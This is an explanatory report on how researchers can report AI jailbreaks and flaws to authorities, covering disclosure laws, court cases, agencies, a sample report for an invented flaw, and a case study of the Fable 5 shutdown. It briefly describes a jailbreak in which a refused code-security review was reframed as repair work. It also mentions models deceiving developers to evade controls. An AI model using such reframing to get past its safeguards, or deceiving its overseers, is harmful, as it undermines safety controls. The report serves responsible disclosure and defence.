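In Belgium and Portugal, the developer cannot veto a report to the national agency, and researchers who tell only the developer about a flaw can lose their legal protection. Belgium's one-day deadline also leaves no time to wait for the developer's reply. A researcher who gave an unresponsive developer two weeks before contacting an authority, which would be reasonable elsewhere, would miss the deadline.

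Belgium also distinguishes especially clearly between confidential reports to the agency, which researchers can make without permission, and publication, which requires the agency's consent. This arrangement suits dangerous jailbreaks well, because an official with no commercial interest in the product decides when publication is safe. It works less well if the agency is slow or reluctant to embarrass a large company.

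French officials who learn of a crime must normally inform prosecutors, which would discourage any researcher unsure whether their testing was legal. Article L2321-4 of the Defence Code lifts this duty when someone acting in good faith reports a vulnerability only to ANSSI. The agency also keeps the person's identity and methods confidential, and can warn the operator itself. But if the developer works out who the researcher was, it can still file a criminal complaint or sue. On a strict reading, the exemption does not cover a researcher who has also told the developer, so anyone relying on it should ask ANSSI before contacting the company.

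It is unclear how far these laws cover AI behaviour. They concern vulnerabilities in information systems, which plainly include a bug that lets an attacker take over an AI coding tool. The Belgian and Portuguese laws build on the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive, which defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. Under EU law, cyber threats include events that could harm a system's users or "other persons". A jailbreak that helps someone build a weapon might therefore qualify, though lawmakers were probably thinking of harm through hacked systems. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice without being manipulated probably would not qualify.

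These laws also have effect only within their own legal systems. If a researcher in Brussels tests a model that runs on servers in California, Belgian law can't stop the developer from suing in a US court.

#### Reform in the UK and Germany

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access a crime and has no defence for good-faith research. In December 2025, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, announced that the government was looking at a defence for researchers who meet "certain safeguards", according to the CyberUp Campaign's *Security Minister* (2025). The May 2026 King's Speech, which set out the government's legislative programme, included plans to change the act.

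People briefed on the UK's plans told The Record (*UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*) that the safeguards would limit the defence to scanning internet-connected systems. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability, before confirming it was real. They would also have to be British nationals with a particular professional accreditation, which about 300 people hold. Testing a jailbreak is not scanning, so the defence would apparently not protect most AI researchers.

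The British government reportedly fears that a broad defence would give criminals legal cover. The concern is fair because a thief caught with a customer database could claim to be a researcher. But people in the industry told The Record that Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States have less restrictive rules and that none has reported trouble prosecuting cybercriminals. Belgium also requires a prompt report to an authority, which most criminals would find hard to fake.

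In July 2026, the government told the House of Lords that the defence belonged in a National Security Bill it had not yet published, according to *Policy Pulse*. Until a new law takes effect, researchers have to trust prosecutors to consider the public interest. One researcher told The Record that a senior police officer had advised him not to worry, because prosecutors would take it into account. Like the US Justice Department's policy, such advice is reassuring but gives researchers no right to rely on it.

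In Germany, a programmer investigating a fault for a client found a password in software made by Modern Solution, a company serving online retailers. The password opened a database with the details of hundreds of thousands of shoppers. In January 2024 a court fined him €3,000 for unauthorised access, and a higher court upheld the conviction. In November 2024 the Justice Ministry circulated a draft law to exempt people who access a system to find a security flaw and intend to report it, including directly to the Federal Office for Information Security, the national cybersecurity agency. The governing coalition collapsed the same month and the draft lapsed. The next coalition promised in 2025 to give security researchers legal certainty, but researchers in Germany would need to check whether parliament has acted before relying on that promise.

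Other countries are considering similar laws. Latvia's defence ministry, for example, consulted the public until late August 2026 on a safe harbor for researchers, according to *Policy Pulse*.

### Two court rulings on publication

A researcher who wants to publish over a company's objection may face an injunction, a court order forbidding publication. Two European courts reached opposite results in disputes over similar research, and Flavio Garcia was a researcher on both projects.

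In 2008, researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands worked out how to clone cards that used the Mifare Classic, a chip made by NXP. The chip was in Dutch transit cards, London's Oyster card and passes for many buildings, including government offices. The university told the Dutch government on 7 March because national security might be at stake, and told NXP two days later. When the researchers prepared to publish a scientific paper in October, NXP asked a court in Arnhem to block publication.

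In July, the Dutch court refused to block publication. It gave great weight to freedom of expression and to the public's interest in learning about serious flaws in a widely used chip. NXP argued that publication would damage it and its customers, but the judge attributed the damage mainly to the sale of a defective chip. The researchers published on schedule.

*Volkswagen v Garcia* (2013) concerned a chip that stops a car from starting without the right key. Garcia, by then at the University of Birmingham, and two colleagues in the Netherlands had found weaknesses in the chip's secret algorithm. They had told the manufacturer about them months before they planned to present a paper. Volkswagen, which used the chip in many of its cars, asked the High Court in London to keep the algorithm out of the paper, and the researchers would not remove it.

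The English judge granted a temporary injunction. The researchers had taken the algorithm from a commercial locksmith's program that had been on sale online for years, rather than extracting it from the chip. The judge thought that the program's makers had probably obtained it improperly and that the researchers should have realised this. He recognised the value of academic freedom but gave more weight to the risk that the paper would help thieves steal cars. The researchers finally published in 2015, after agreeing to remove one sentence.

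The main difference between the two cases was how the researchers had obtained the secret. Someone who finds a jailbreak by typing prompts into a public chatbot is in a position like Radboud's, while someone who finds it by studying leaked source code is closer to Garcia's. The amount of detail disclosed also mattered, since Volkswagen objected mainly to publishing the algorithm, not to the news that its cars were vulnerable. Neither ruling binds courts elsewhere, and American judges are especially reluctant to ban publication in advance.

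Both companies tried to stop a publication. A researcher who gives the full method to an authority in confidence, and tells the public only that a safeguard fails, avoids most of the harm that persuaded the English judge. Radboud had shown the government its attack months before anyone asked a court to block the paper, and Dutch officials used that time to assess the risk to their own buildings.

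## Which authorities can take a report, and how to make one

The Dutch government could act on Radboud's warning because it controlled some of the buildings at risk. Someone who finds an AI flaw rarely has such an obvious authority to tell. Most bodies with the technical staff to check a jailbreak can't order a developer to fix it, and most regulators with that power have little experience of jailbreaks.

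In the US, an authority may not know about a flaw until a finder reports it. According to Merken and Scarcella's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026), no federal system generally requires developers to report dangerous AI behaviour when they discover it. Existing reporting duties mostly begin after something has gone wrong, such as a data breach or an incident that matters to investors.

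### CERT/CC and CISA

CERT/CC accepts reports from anyone about any company's product. It is a university body rather than an authority, but its policy says sponsors may see a finding before publication, and CISA is a sponsor. A report may therefore reach the US government.

CERT/CC first checks the report and decides whether to take the case. It says it can decline a valid report because the flaw is minor or it lacks the time. If it accepts, it contacts the developer as soon as practical, so this route doesn't suit a finder who has a good reason to keep the developer unaware. CERT/CC has the final say over what it publishes, but the finder still owns the information and can take it to a regulator at any time.

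CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* allows a pseudonym and a throwaway email address. CERT/CC gives the finder's contact details to vendors unless the finder objects. According to CERT/CC's *For Reporters*, everyone who joins an accepted case can see the initial report, and if a jailbreak affects several models, that can include the developer's competitors. The form has a separate comments box that CERT/CC keeps private, which is the right place to mention an NDA or a fear of retaliation. Dangerous outputs should not go in either the report or the comments box.

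CISA used to take reports through CERT/CC's online platform, VINCE. Poireault (2026) writes in *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* that CISA moved to its own platform, VINCE-NT, on 17 September 2026. Since 17 November, anyone who wants CISA to act has had to use VINCE-NT. Reports to CERT/CC can still go through VINCE.

CISA lists AI among the technologies its disclosure programme covers. By law it can receive information about security vulnerabilities relating to critical infrastructure, and the legal definition of a vulnerability includes anything that could help defeat "a security control". A jailbreak arguably fits that definition if a model's safeguards count as a security control. The link to critical infrastructure is easier to show if the jailbreak helps someone attack a power grid than if it produces a recipe for poison. CISA coordinates with the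 developer and can publish a warning, but its binding directives apply to federal civilian agencies, not to AI companies.

Researchers can also use a form or email to tell CISA that attackers are already exploiting a vulnerability, according to The Record's *CISA to allow researchers to report vulnerabilities*. *Policy Pulse* says the form has a field for the vulnerability's CVE number, the standard public identifier for software flaws. Few jailbreaks have a CVE number, so this route mostly suits ordinary bugs in AI products.

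### What CERT/CC did with two shared jailbreaks

SC Media reported that David Kuszmar, who found the ChatGPT-4o jailbreak that CERT/CC described in January 2025, first tried and failed to contact OpenAI directly. CERT/CC gave him another way to get the finding to the company.

The advisory that followed in April 2025 was more complicated because it covered two jailbreaks that worked on many companies' models. Kuszmar had reported one and Jacob Liddle the other. CERT/CC notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It published on 25 April, which gave the first five companies 50 days, Meta 38 and X 17. The advisory names Microsoft's Copilot as affected but does not list Microsoft among the notified vendors.

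DeepSeek said the first finding was a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in its system's architecture, and CERT/CC recorded DeepSeek as not affected. CERT/CC's vendor list shows no statement from any of the other six companies, but CERT/CC wrote elsewhere in the advisory that various vendors had provided statements and changed their services. Readers therefore can't tell which company fixed what.

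CERT/CC still got the same finding to seven companies and published it without needing any of them to agree, which neither finder could easily have done alone. It rated each jailbreak low in severity by itself, but considered the risk greater because so many services shared the weakness.

The advisory also outlined how both jailbreaks worked. That was defensible for low-severity techniques, but publishing the same detail about a jailbreak that reliably helps with a chemical weapon would be reckless. Anyone who finds such a jailbreak should ask CERT/CC what it intends to publish before handing over the method.

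### Federal testing and the new clearinghouse

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small division of the US Commerce Department, tests advanced models and may have the expertise to judge a dangerous finding. It works mainly with developers and cannot order them to do anything.

In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its reports, though the center was expected to keep evaluating models internally. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the Journal's account that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave the order. Later that month, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter asking the administration to let the center publish where possible. The letter cites the Journal, so it isn't independent confirmation of the order. But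 the Associated Press reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader, in a story that ABC News (2026) carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*.

By then the center had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that the White House connection was informal and had raised concerns about the center's independence. A finder who writes to CAISSI should therefore expect no public result and assume that political officials may see the report. That could help a finder who wants quick action, but it is a drawback for one who wants a neutral technical opinion.

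The White House also has its own task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on 4 October 2026. Geller (2026) writes in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that the task force will coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms, infrastructure operators and civil society groups, and that CISA has no visible part in it. Someone who reports a flaw to CISA can't assume that the task force will hear of it.

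#### Gold Eagle

An executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and others. Its job is to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm the ones that people or AI systems find, and get patches to users. The clearinghouse opened in July as Gold Eagle. According to the White House (2026), it had already begun to take in and rank vulnerabilities.

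Gold Eagle deals mostly with flaws that AI finds in software, not with flaws in AI. A bug in a coding tool would be in scope, but a jailbreak probably would not. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that the clearinghouse coordinates fixes rather than ordering them, and that at launch the administration had not said who would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data.

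*AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a September alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run Gold Eagle together, and that it passes findings to suppliers through VINCE. CISA still told people with traditional reports to use VINCE directly, so an individual with one flaw to report has little reason to start with Gold Eagle. A 2015 law protects companies from some liability when they share information about cyber threats, but it was due to expire on 30 September 2026, so an organisation should check whether Congress renewed it before relying on it. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* reports that Gold Eagle's success depends on whether industry trusts the system enough to share its findings.

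### US regulators and prosecutors

SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to take reports of critical safety incidents from the public as well as from developers. A report includes the date, a short description of the incident, why it qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The office must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review those from the public. It can pass reports to other parts of the state and federal governments, but it cannot order a fix.

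The channel is also narrow, because most kinds of critical safety incident require that someone has already been harmed. The main exception is a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Even a very dangerous jailbreak is not an incident under this definition if nobody has yet used it to hurt anyone.

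The state attorney general is often a better choice. California's SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties against large developers that make them. Attorneys general in every state can also enforce broader laws against deceptive business practices.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has similar authority nationally. Merken and Scarcella explain that it could pursue a developer for concealing known security weaknesses or making inaccurate claims about its safeguards. It can demand documents and obtain binding orders, though it usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. Anyone can report to the FTC online without giving a name. But other law enforcement agencies can search the database where the commission keeps consumer reports, so the finder should never put a working jailbreak in the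 form. A short account of the false claim, with an offer to send evidence securely, is enough to start.

The FTC and the attorneys general don't act for the person who complains and may never reply. They are also poorly placed to stop an attack that is about to happen. If a finder knows of someone using a model to build a weapon, the right recipient is the FBI, which has a coordinator for weapons of mass destruction in each field office. The Justice Department can prosecute the user. According to Merken and Scarcella, it could also use existing fraud, securities and computer crime laws against a developer that knowingly or recklessly allowed an AI system to commit a crime.

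### The European Union

The EU AI Office has the strongest powers over the makers of general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, run its own tests on a model, require a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply with the rules.

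In November 2025 the European Commission opened a secure online tool for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act to its AI Office. The tool is for people with a professional connection to a model's developer. They can write in any official EU language, stay anonymous, and use an encrypted inbox to answer questions and follow the case. The office keeps their identity confidential, but it may have to question the developer, and a detail that only a few employees knew could reveal the source.

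Outsiders have weaker rights. Under Article 85 of the act, anyone can complain to a national market surveillance authority about a suspected breach. These authorities mainly supervise AI systems, such as hiring tools, rather than the general-purpose models underneath them. They must take the complaint into account but don't have to give the complainant a decision. Under Article 89, a company that builds its product on someone else's model can complain to the AI Office about that model's developer. The company has to identify the rule and explain how the developer broke it.

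The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can alert it to a dangerous flaw even if the flaw breaks no rule. Under Article 90, the panel can send a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, and the Commission can then investigate. Outsiders can't require the panel to issue an alert, but a researcher can send a well-documented finding to the panel or the AI Office and ask them to consider it. This route probably suits a universal chemical-weapons jailbreak better than an ordinary complaint does.

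#### National response teams and the Cyber Resilience Act

The NIS2 directive requires each member state to choose a computer security incident response team to coordinate vulnerability disclosure. Anyone can report a flaw to the team, which must keep them anonymous if they ask. The team finds and contacts the companies concerned, helps negotiate the timing of publication, and works with teams in other countries if the flaw affects those countries too. Like CERT/CC, it mediates and generally can't order a developer to fix a model.

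The Cyber Resilience Act adds a second route. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are using, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Article 15 lets anyone else report a vulnerability voluntarily to a national team or to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Both must protect the confidentiality of what they receive, but if the report says that attackers are already using the flaw, the national team must inform the manufacturer without undue delay. Article 15 formally applies only from 11 December 2027. Until then, a finder can make much the same report under NIS2.

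The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and hardware products, along with any remote processing that a product needs for one of its functions and that the manufacturer designed or had designed under its responsibility, so only some hosted models fall under it. A chatbot that people use only through a website is probably outside the act. If the same developer sells a desktop application that can't work without the model, the model may count as part of the product. When one company's application calls another developer's general model, the act covers the application but probably not the model, because the application's maker did not have the model designed. Commercially supplied model weights that customers download look more like an ordinary software product.

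The act also leaves the same doubt as NIS2 about whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability.

### The United Kingdom and China

The UK has no single AI regulator. Its AI Security Institute probably has the best technical knowledge for assessing a dangerous jailbreak, but it has no legal power to make a developer change a model. *Policy Pulse* noted in June that the institute was still publishing detailed evaluations after its American counterpart had been told to stop. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, runs a vulnerability reporting service for UK government websites and systems. It can advise on other serious threats but does not regulate AI companies.

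Each regulator with enforcement powers covers one kind of harm. The Information Commissioner's Office can order changes and impose fines if a model exposes personal data. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company that misleads consumers about its safeguards. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can act against harmful content on services covered by the Online Safety Act, including some chatbots. None of them clearly covers a model that gives good advice on chemical weapons. For that, a confidential report to the AI Security Institute, or to the police if an attack seems likely, makes more sense than a complaint to one of these regulators.

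In China, regulations in force since September 2021 give a company two days to report a vulnerability in its network product to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology after learning of it. The rules encourage, but do not require, individual finders to report to the ministry too. Finders normally may not publish a vulnerability before the company has a fix. They also may not share an unpublished vulnerability with any foreign organisation or individual except the product's provider. A researcher in China could therefore tell an American developer about a flaw in its product, but would risk breaking the law by reporting it to CERT/CC or the EU AI Office.

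The Alibaba case shows that the ministry expects to be told about flaws early. In November 2021, an Alibaba engineer reported Log4Shell to the Apache Software Foundation, as coordinated disclosure normally requires. The ministry later suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to it as well.

Jailbreaks may fall outside the vulnerability rules, which lawmakers wrote for conventional software and hardware. China's 2023 measures on generative AI offer a clearer route. Users can complain to the authorities about a service that breaks the rules, and officials can order its provider to correct the problem or suspend the service.

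### The channels compared

| Body | Who may report, and what | Does it tell the developer? | The finder's identity | What it can order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Anyone; vulnerabilities, including some jailbreaks | Yes, if it takes the case | Pseudonyms allowed; withholds names on request | Nothing, but it can publish |
| CISA | Anyone; vulnerabilities, especially in critical infrastructure | Yes | Accepted anonymous reports through VINCE | Federal civilian agencies only |
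| CAISSI | Mainly works with developers; no clear public route | Likely | No clear rule for outsiders | Nothing |
| Gold Eagle | Participating organisations; software vulnerabilities | Yes, through VINCE | Depends on the terms of participation | Nothing |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Developers and the public; critical safety incidents | No fixed rule | Incident reports are exempt from public records requests | Nothing |
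| FTC and state attorneys general | Anyone; deceptive or unfair conduct | Usually once they investigate | Name often optional; rules vary by state | Can demand evidence and seek court orders |
| EU AI Office | People with a work connection, through its tool; business customers, by complaint | When it investigates | Anonymous through the tool | Fixes, restrictions, recalls and fines |
| EU national response teams | Anyone; vulnerabilities | Yes, as mediator | Anonymous on request | Generally nothing |
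| UK AI Security Institute | No formal public complaints role | Likely | No special statutory rule | Nothing |
| UK regulators | Anyone; harms within each one's remit | Usually once they investigate | Varies | Changes and fines within that remit |
| China's industry ministry | Companies must report; individuals may | Normally involves the provider | No strong guarantee | Corrections by the provider |

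The table suggests that a finder may need to report to both a coordinator, which can get a shared jailbreak to eight developers, and a regulator, which can force one of them to act. The two reports do not have to contain the same material.

### What FLARE-AI adds

Even specialists struggle to find these channels. Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers did not know about the reporting routes at OpenAI and Anthropic, and even fewer knew about CERT/CC or CISA. The forms also differ widely, with 53 fields in one and only seven in another. To build FLARE-AI, the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including CERT/CC, CISA and several developers.

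The FLARE-AI tool opens with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could use it maliciously, and whether it involves sexual images of children. The answers determine which further questions appear. A finder must complete six fields and can complete up to 30. The tool then suggests recipients and turns the answers into a structured file that the recipients' software can read.

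The finder can download the file without sending it to anyone, and the tool keeps no central copy. Finders who want to send it can choose from dozens of recipients, including CERT/CC, which still decides whether to take the case.

FLARE-AI automatically adds the developer of any model named in a report to the distribution list. This is helpful for most reports, but a finder who fears that managers will destroy evidence should check the list before sending. It is safer to use the tool to organise the facts, then download the result and deliver it separately to a regulator.

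Longpre and colleagues tested early versions of the tool with security researchers, who entered real flaws they had found before. They then fixed confusing terms and added missing options. They have not yet measured whether the tool produces more reports or faster repairs. They acknowledge that a system for collecting flaws can attract attackers. Not storing reports centrally reduces that danger, but every recipient still gets a copy.

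### Preparing the report

The first step is to get legal advice, because it can change who receives the report and what it contains. A lawyer can check whether an NDA has an exception, whether the testing was lawful, and which recipients the relevant whistleblower law covers. The lawyer can also approach an authority without naming the client. If an attack may be hours away, waiting for advice isn't practical, but the finder can send a brief warning that leaves out the method while looking for a lawyer.

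The finder should next write down what action would reduce the danger, then look for a body that can take it. For a false safety claim, that may be an attorney general. If eight companies need to change their filters, it is a coordinator. A body with "AI safety" in its name may not have the necessary powers. CAISSI, for example, has no enforcement powers. Before sending anything sensitive, the finder can describe the type of problem in a sentence and ask whether the office handles it.

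The report should begin with effects. An official needs to know what an ordinary user can get the system to do, who could be hurt and whether this is already happening. "The model gives accurate help with making a nerve agent" is more useful than three pages on the structure of a prompt, and safer, because the first person to open the message may be a receptionist or a contractor. The reporter can send the method later to the few people who have to reproduce the flaw.

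The finder should leave hazardous outputs out of the first message, but can say that they exist, describe them in general terms, and ask for a secure way to deliver them. Before sending them, the finder should confirm the channel with someone technical at the authority, reached through a published phone number or address, since an impostor could ask for the same files. Until then, keeping one encrypted copy offline is safer than keeping several in email accounts. CERT/CC accepts a single file through its form and invites finders to ask for other arrangements, but instructions for making a weapon should not go into a case that other companies can read.

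Next, the finder should include the record of notice to the developer, with any replies that favour the developer. If an official later learns that the report left out the developer's promise of a fix for the following week, they will wonder what else is missing.

Finally, the finder should mark trade secrets and put them in a separate attachment. US freedom of information law exempts confidential commercial information, but an official can't easily apply the exemption to a page that looks like ordinary correspondence. It can also be a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authority, and a clear label warns them of that risk. Marking every page confidential is less helpful because it makes the few passages that need protection harder to find.

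#### An outline for an invented flaw

Suppose a freelance tester for an invented company, Larkfield AI, finds that its hosted model, Larkfield 2, can be tricked into helping with a chemical weapon. Larkfield later announces that its safeguards blocked every attempt in outside testing. The tester's lawyer sends a report to California's attorney general, because the false announcement may violate SB 53.

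| Part | What the report might say |
|---|---|
| Summary | A customer can get Larkfield 2 to give expert-level help with making a chemical weapon. The model is still on sale. |
| Evidence | The method worked in 62 of 100 fresh conversations between 28 and 30 September. A chemist whom Larkfield hired judged a sample of the answers accurate. |
| Suspected violation | Larkfield's launch report says its safeguards blocked every attempt in outside testing. My results, which Larkfield had before the launch, contradict this. |
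| Notice to the developer | I reported the flaw on 1 October. On 2 November, Larkfield replied that it accepted the remaining risk and would not change the model. Copies are in Attachment A. |
| Uncertainty | I have not tested the model since 30 September. Larkfield may have changed it. I know of no real attack that used this method. |
| Material held back | The prompts and full answers are not enclosed. I hold one encrypted copy and will deliver it through a secure channel that your office confirms. |
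| Request | Please obtain Larkfield's test records and ask qualified government chemists to assess the answers. |
| Confidentiality | Attachment B may contain Larkfield's trade secrets. I submit it in confidence, solely to report a suspected violation of law. Please contact my lawyer before sharing it or my name. |

Reporting 62 successes in 100 attempts is more informative than saying "it usually works". If the attempts were independent, the true success rate is probably between about 52% and 71%. Five attempts would give a far wider range. The report includes the chemist's opinion because the success rate doesn't show whether the answers are dangerous.

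If Larkfield had published the tester's results accurately, the tester might have no violation to report and would need advice on a different recipient or legal basis.

### Whether the authority can be trusted

An authority with expert staff and good intentions can still leak a finding by accident. In January 2024, hackers broke into a CISA system that held security information about American chemical facilities. CISA found no evidence that they had taken the data, but the breach shows that an agency can be a poor place to store instructions for exploiting a flaw.

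Officials can also keep a vulnerability secret for their own use. The NSA knew for years about a flaw in Microsoft Windows and built a hacking tool, EternalBlue, to exploit it. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April 2017. The following month, the WannaCry attack used it to spread to computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. Microsoft had released a patch in March, but many users hadn't installed it.

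The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose security flaws or keep them for intelligence work. CISA says that reports made through its disclosure programme, which exists to get flaws fixed, do not go through that process. It is less clear what happens to flaws that reach the government through Gold Eagle, where the Department of War is a partner and the NSA was consulted on the design. A finder who cares about this may want to ask before submitting.

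The same concern applies outside the United States. Britain's GCHQ says it normally favours disclosing vulnerabilities but sometimes keeps them secret. In 2023, researchers at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, said that vulnerability reports to China's industry ministry could reach the Ministry of State Security, which conducts hacking operations. The same year, more than 50 security experts warned EU lawmakers that compulsory reports under the Cyber Resilience Act would give many governments access to unfixed flaws.

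The temptation is probably smaller for jailbreaks. An agency that uses one on a hosted model leaves traces in the developer's logs, and a government may be able to get a version with fewer safeguards by asking. But using a jailbreak on downloadable weights leaves no such traces, and a bug that exposes customers' conversations would interest almost any intelligence service. Finders should be most careful with flaws that, like this bug, give access to other people's data or machines.

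A finder can still report the flaw while limiting the damage the report might do. Sending it to one competent authority is safer than sending it to several. The first message can include enough detail for an official to judge the danger but not enough to repeat the attack, and the finder can demonstrate the flaw in person instead of sending a file. It also helps to ask in writing who will see the material, whether the agency will share it with intelligence services or foreign partners, and when it will tell the developer. An official may be unable to promise much, but a refusal to answer is a reason to withhold the attack method and try another authority.

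## What happened when findings reached the authorities

A finder has little control over what officials do with a report. In June 2026, officials who were already at odds with Anthropic took about a day to act on a report about its model Fable 5. Few other confidential reports about an AI flaw have become so well known, though much of the available information comes from unnamed officials and company sources.

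### How Fable 5 went offline and came back

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing.

Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and promptly told Anthropic, according to Nolan. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about another matter, and they encouraged him to take it to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. When Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day, he described the jailbreak but also said he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies.

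Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five companies besides Amazon contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning. The NSA reviewed Amazon's findings before the government acted, and the administration judged the evidence sufficient, according to Digital Today.

On Friday, officials tried for hours to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and barred all foreign nationals from using either model. US rules treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the country, so the order covered some of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, and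 by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, realised what the order meant, he called the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who told him that taking the models offline was the goal.

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. A US official told Axios that the NSA and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, considered Anthropic's first changes inadequate, and that agencies gradually approved later ones. The government let some US organisations back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

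### Whether Anthropic consented

None of these accounts says whether Anthropic agreed to Amazon's conversation with the government, objected beforehand, or was even asked. Anthropic knew about the finding but apparently not about the conversation. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, it could say only that it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the directive. Amazon therefore probably acted without Anthropic's consent, but not against a refusal it knew about.

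It is also unclear whether Amazon or the government started the conversation. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. This is consistent with Amazon's public statement that governments often "seek our counsel on potential security risks" and that it keeps those discussions private. If officials did ask, Amazon's choice was easier to defend, because a company that knows of a security problem shouldn't have to hide it from a government that asks.

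The public accounts also don't show whether a contract restricted Amazon. Anthropic gave Glasswing partners looser terms in May, but those terms concerned what the partners discovered by using Mythos, not weaknesses in Anthropic's own safeguards.

### Three views of the same jailbreak

The researchers gave the models open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code in which the researchers had planted vulnerabilities. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but complied when the researchers presented the task as ordinary repair work. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test the repairs. Kahn (2026) explains in *‘Fix this code’* that this could matter to an attacker because the model has to find a vulnerability before it can repair it, so the repairs reveal where the vulnerabilities are.

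David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's account on X. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, that officials asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a senior official blaming the company's "recklessness" and reports that the workaround gave access to the more advanced model's full cyber abilities.

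Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disputes that. Anthropic ran the report's examples through other models and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had written exploit code in only one case, and every model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could do the same. Anthropic concluded that the technique had entered the classifiers' safety margin but had not reached anything dangerous.

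Katie Moussouris read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request before the government issued its order. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she described the behaviour as what defenders do every day and said removing it would make the model worse at fixing bugs. She also wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report.

| Disputed point | Administration | Anthropic | Moussouris |
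|---|---|---|---|
| What the jailbreak reached | Dangerous cyber abilities | Routine defensive work that weaker models can also do | Routine defensive work |
| Whether Anthropic refused to act | Yes, after hours of requests | No; officials gave it 90 minutes and no details | Not addressed |
| Whether a fix was possible | Yes, easily | Yes, but it blocks more harmless requests | Not without weakening the model for defenders |
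| What the government should have done | Export controls, as a last resort | Followed a fair legal process grounded in technical facts | Left the models available |

The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic refused, but they may be describing the same phone calls. Anthropic argued on Friday that the finding was minor and that other models could do the same. An official who wanted the model offline by mid-afternoon could reasonably have taken this as a refusal, while Anthropic could have believed it was still discussing what needed fixing. Other details are harder to reconcile. The official told Fox Business that Anthropic had said Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to the company denied that there was a retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

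Anthropic has the better evidence on severity, because it named the models it tested and others can repeat the comparison. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new scores zero on the scale Anthropic later drafted. But the test used Amazon's examples, which were known or planted vulnerabilities, and Anthropic itself called the known ones minor and relatively simple. Weaker models can match Fable 5 on easy examples without matching it on hard ones. The worrying possibility was that the same wording, applied to the code of a bank or a power company, would get Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities that no weaker model could. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it has not published a test on harder code that would settle this. The administration has also not published evidence that the jailbreak did more than Anthropic says.

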